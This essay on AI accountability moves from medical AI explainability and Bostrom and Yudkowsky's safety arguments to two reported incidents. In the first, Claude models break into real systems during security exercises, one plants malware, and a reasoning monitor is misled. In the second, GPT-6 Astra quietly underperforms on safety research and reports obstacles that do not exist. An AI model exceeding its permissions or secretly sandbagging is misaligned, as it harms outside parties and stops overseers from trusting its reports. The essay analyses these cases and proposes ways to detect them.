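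The ICRC regretted the result and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the existing law of war applies until states agree on new rules. A commander who releases a weapon without being able to limit its effects may therefore already be breaking the law. But the law has no agreed standard for how much she must know before releasing it.

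### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London uses these examples to argue that a general preference for explainable AI systems over more accurate ones could harm patients. Medical theories are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a treatment works, while a careful trial can show that it works even if nobody can explain why. London would confine each system to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

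Suppose 100 of 10,000 people screened have cancer. An opaque system finds 90 of the cancers and a readable one finds 80, and both raise the same number of false alarms. A hospital that insists on the readable system misses ten more cancers, and it is hard to see how an explanation could make up for that for those ten patients.

A system can be accurate on past records and dangerous in use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. A readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, but only because doctors had considered them high-risk and sent many of them straight to intensive care. The researchers decided not to use the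 neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody had noticed.

Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 15% without it, and 10% of other patients die. A model that puts the asthma patients' risk at 5% matches the hospital's records. If the hospital relies on the model and sends them home, their death rate triples. Testing the model on more of the hospital's old records would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records also got intensive care.

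London can answer that a hospital should test what happens when doctors act on the predictions, as it would test a drug. That seems right, but such a trial might reveal the mistake only after patients had died from it, whereas somebody who could read the model would have spotted it before the trial began. Readability is useful here for deciding what is safe to try, even if a trial gives better evidence about what works.

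The comparison with drugs is also weak because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's performance depends on local patients, equipment and records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a sepsis warning system then in use at hundreds of American hospitals. At the hospital they studied, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alarms for 18% of all patients. This is a stronger reason to distrust a supplier's figures than to reject the view of London, who asks for proof that a system works at the task in question. But it suggests that hospitals need to keep repeating the proof.

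A system that accurately predicts the effects of treatments can still rank them by a goal the patient doesn't share. Rosalind McDougall argued in *Computer knows best?* (2019) that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments, put longer life first. Some patients would rather have fewer months with less pain. They need to know that the software ranks by survival, though not how it calculates survival, and their doctor has to be able to rank the options differently.

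### What the trials found

The best evidence for London's position comes from breast screening. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores.

| | With AI | Without AI |
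|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of women wrongly recalled | 1.5% | 1.4% |

AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings matter because many of them are tumours that screening missed. The researchers, who published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, established that AI did not noticeably increase the number of these cancers, but the difference between 82 and 93 could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers that AI found may also have been too slow-growing ever to cause harm.

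The women in this trial benefited from a neural network that nobody could fully explain. However, radiologists made the final decisions, and they could examine the suspicious areas that the software marked on the riskier scans. The trial is good evidence for letting an opaque system direct a doctor's attention, but it doesn't show what would happen if the system decided alone.

Doctors do not reliably catch a system that is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without help. A good model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if the model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, a difference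 small enough to be due to chance. Some of those explanations highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. Explanations of this kind are a poor substitute for testing a system properly before doctors rely on it.

London's argument is harder to apply to lending. A screening programme eventually learns about most of the cancers it missed, but a lender can find out which refused applicants would have repaid only by lending to some of them as an experiment, so it seldom has comparable proof that its decisions are right. A patient and her doctor also want the same result, whereas a refused applicant may want an explanation because the lender's interests differ from hers. Showing that the decision was accurate for the lender's purposes doesn't address that concern.

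### Deep Blue and the limits of prediction

A drug or a screening system does one job, so researchers can test it at that job. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what assurance anyone could have about a general-purpose AI, which may face situations nobody has thought to test.

The designer of a toaster imagines a slice of bread and works out what the heating element will do to it. If somebody puts in cloth instead, it may catch fire. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, couldn't work like this because there are far too many chess positions to prepare a move for each.

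Deep Blue's programmers could predict only that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a non-local criterion, because it concerns distant consequences instead of the next move.

They think a general-purpose AI needs a similar criterion, such as choosing actions whose consequences don't harm people. Only a system that works out the consequences of its own actions can meet it, and a toaster can't. They admit that this puts engineers in an awkward position. It is like promising that an aeroplane is very safe while having no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They draw three conclusions:

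1. People may be unable to predict an AI's specific behaviour, apart from the fact that it is safe, even if the programmers do everything right.
2. Verifying safety becomes harder, because engineers must verify what the system is trying to do instead of checking its behaviour in every setting.
3. Engineers must treat ethical thinking itself as something to design.

The first conclusion seems sound for any system that is better than its makers at finding solutions. But the chess example makes the rest look easier than it is. The rules of chess define a win exactly, so Deep Blue's makers could test it by playing games and counting wins. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harm. Deep Blue's makers also wrote the formula it used to evaluate positions, so they could read it. A language model's aims come from training, and its developers can't read them in its code. Companies write constitutions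 and similar documents to shape those aims, but training may produce aims that differ from what the company intended.

Deep Blue also had a safeguard that Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't discuss. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would never move a rook diagonally, because the program considered only legal moves. An operator can restrict an AI agent in the same way. An agent with no means of payment can't spend the operator's money, whatever it plans. Such limits hold even when assurance about the agent's aims turns out to be wrong, but they don't remove the need for that assurance, because they protect only against harms that somebody thought of.

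### Models that treated the real world as a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 placed malware in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

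In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had repeatedly described the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Two experiments had changed Anthropic's view. In the first, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record, with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the second, researchers showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the work that had led up to them, and these copies were much more likely to recognise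 a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about the harm.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. Its decision to stop may therefore have been luck, just as agents in reliability tests often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

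These incidents complicate Bostrom and Yudkowsky's second conclusion. The models were trying to solve the exercises people had given them. Anthropic found no other goal, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. An inspector who had verified only what the models were trying to achieve might have been satisfied, but she would also have needed to know what they were prepared to do to achieve it.

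A rule against harmful consequences would not have been enough by itself either. It depends on the system's own estimate of the consequences, and a system that wrongly concludes its surroundings are simulated will estimate the harm at zero. The rule may even make that conclusion more convenient, since the system can then finish the task without appearing to break the rule.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted behaviour this serious. None had combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. When the company later built a simulated test of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models took harmful actions in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to tell how they would behave if they mistook a real situation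 for a simulation.

The written reasoning that misled the company's first investigation also misled a monitor that reviewed such reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught this behaviour in tests. Anthropic also believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, a safeguard that does not require knowing what the models believed.

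### A model that objected without saying so

OpenAI described almost the opposite problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did less than researchers asked for, apparently because it had ethical doubts about the work. Staff noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

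To test this, OpenAI prepared pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. Only names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task in each pair looked like AI safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and 16% in the capability versions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

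The researchers then removed certain runs to see what accounted for the gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* gives the results.

| Runs removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Nearly the whole gap is therefore associated with ethical doubt, and very little of it with a decision anyone could have read. This doesn't prove that the doubt caused the poor work, but OpenAI also found that telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation.

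In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks surprises like Astra's underperformance show that developers don't know what is going on inside their models. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that the model seemed uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to get around safeguards, and that this didn't look malicious. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. On this evidence, over-caution seems the most likely explanation.

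Astra was value-sensitive in that it responded to features of a task that can matter morally. Helping to build a model that evades monitoring could be dangerous if the model were misused. A thoughtful engineer might hesitate too, but she would be expected to say so. A nurse who objects to a treatment can refuse to give it, and the hospital can find somebody else or reconsider. If she secretly gives half the dose, the doctor may conclude that the treatment doesn't work. OpenAI's researchers could similarly have mistaken Astra's withheld effort for evidence that a safety method was useless.

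This bears on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's third conclusion, that engineers must design ethical thinking. They would have to design a system that not only recognises a moral problem but also raises its objection openly and leaves the decision to someone accountable for it. Training may have rewarded the opposite behaviour. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for results. One of the automatic graders tended to score quiet withholding higher than either open refusal or full help, but OpenAI could not establish whether that grader was the cause.

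An operator can't reliably detect such behaviour from an agent's output, because poor work looks much the same whether the agent objects to the task or lacks the ability to do it. The operator could borrow OpenAI's method of matched tasks. A lender, for example, might give an agent the same loan files twice and ask both times only for a list of errors in them. One set of instructions would describe the purpose as collecting debts, and the other as offering borrowers more time. If the agent regularly found fewer errors under one description, the lender would know that something other than the files was affecting its work.
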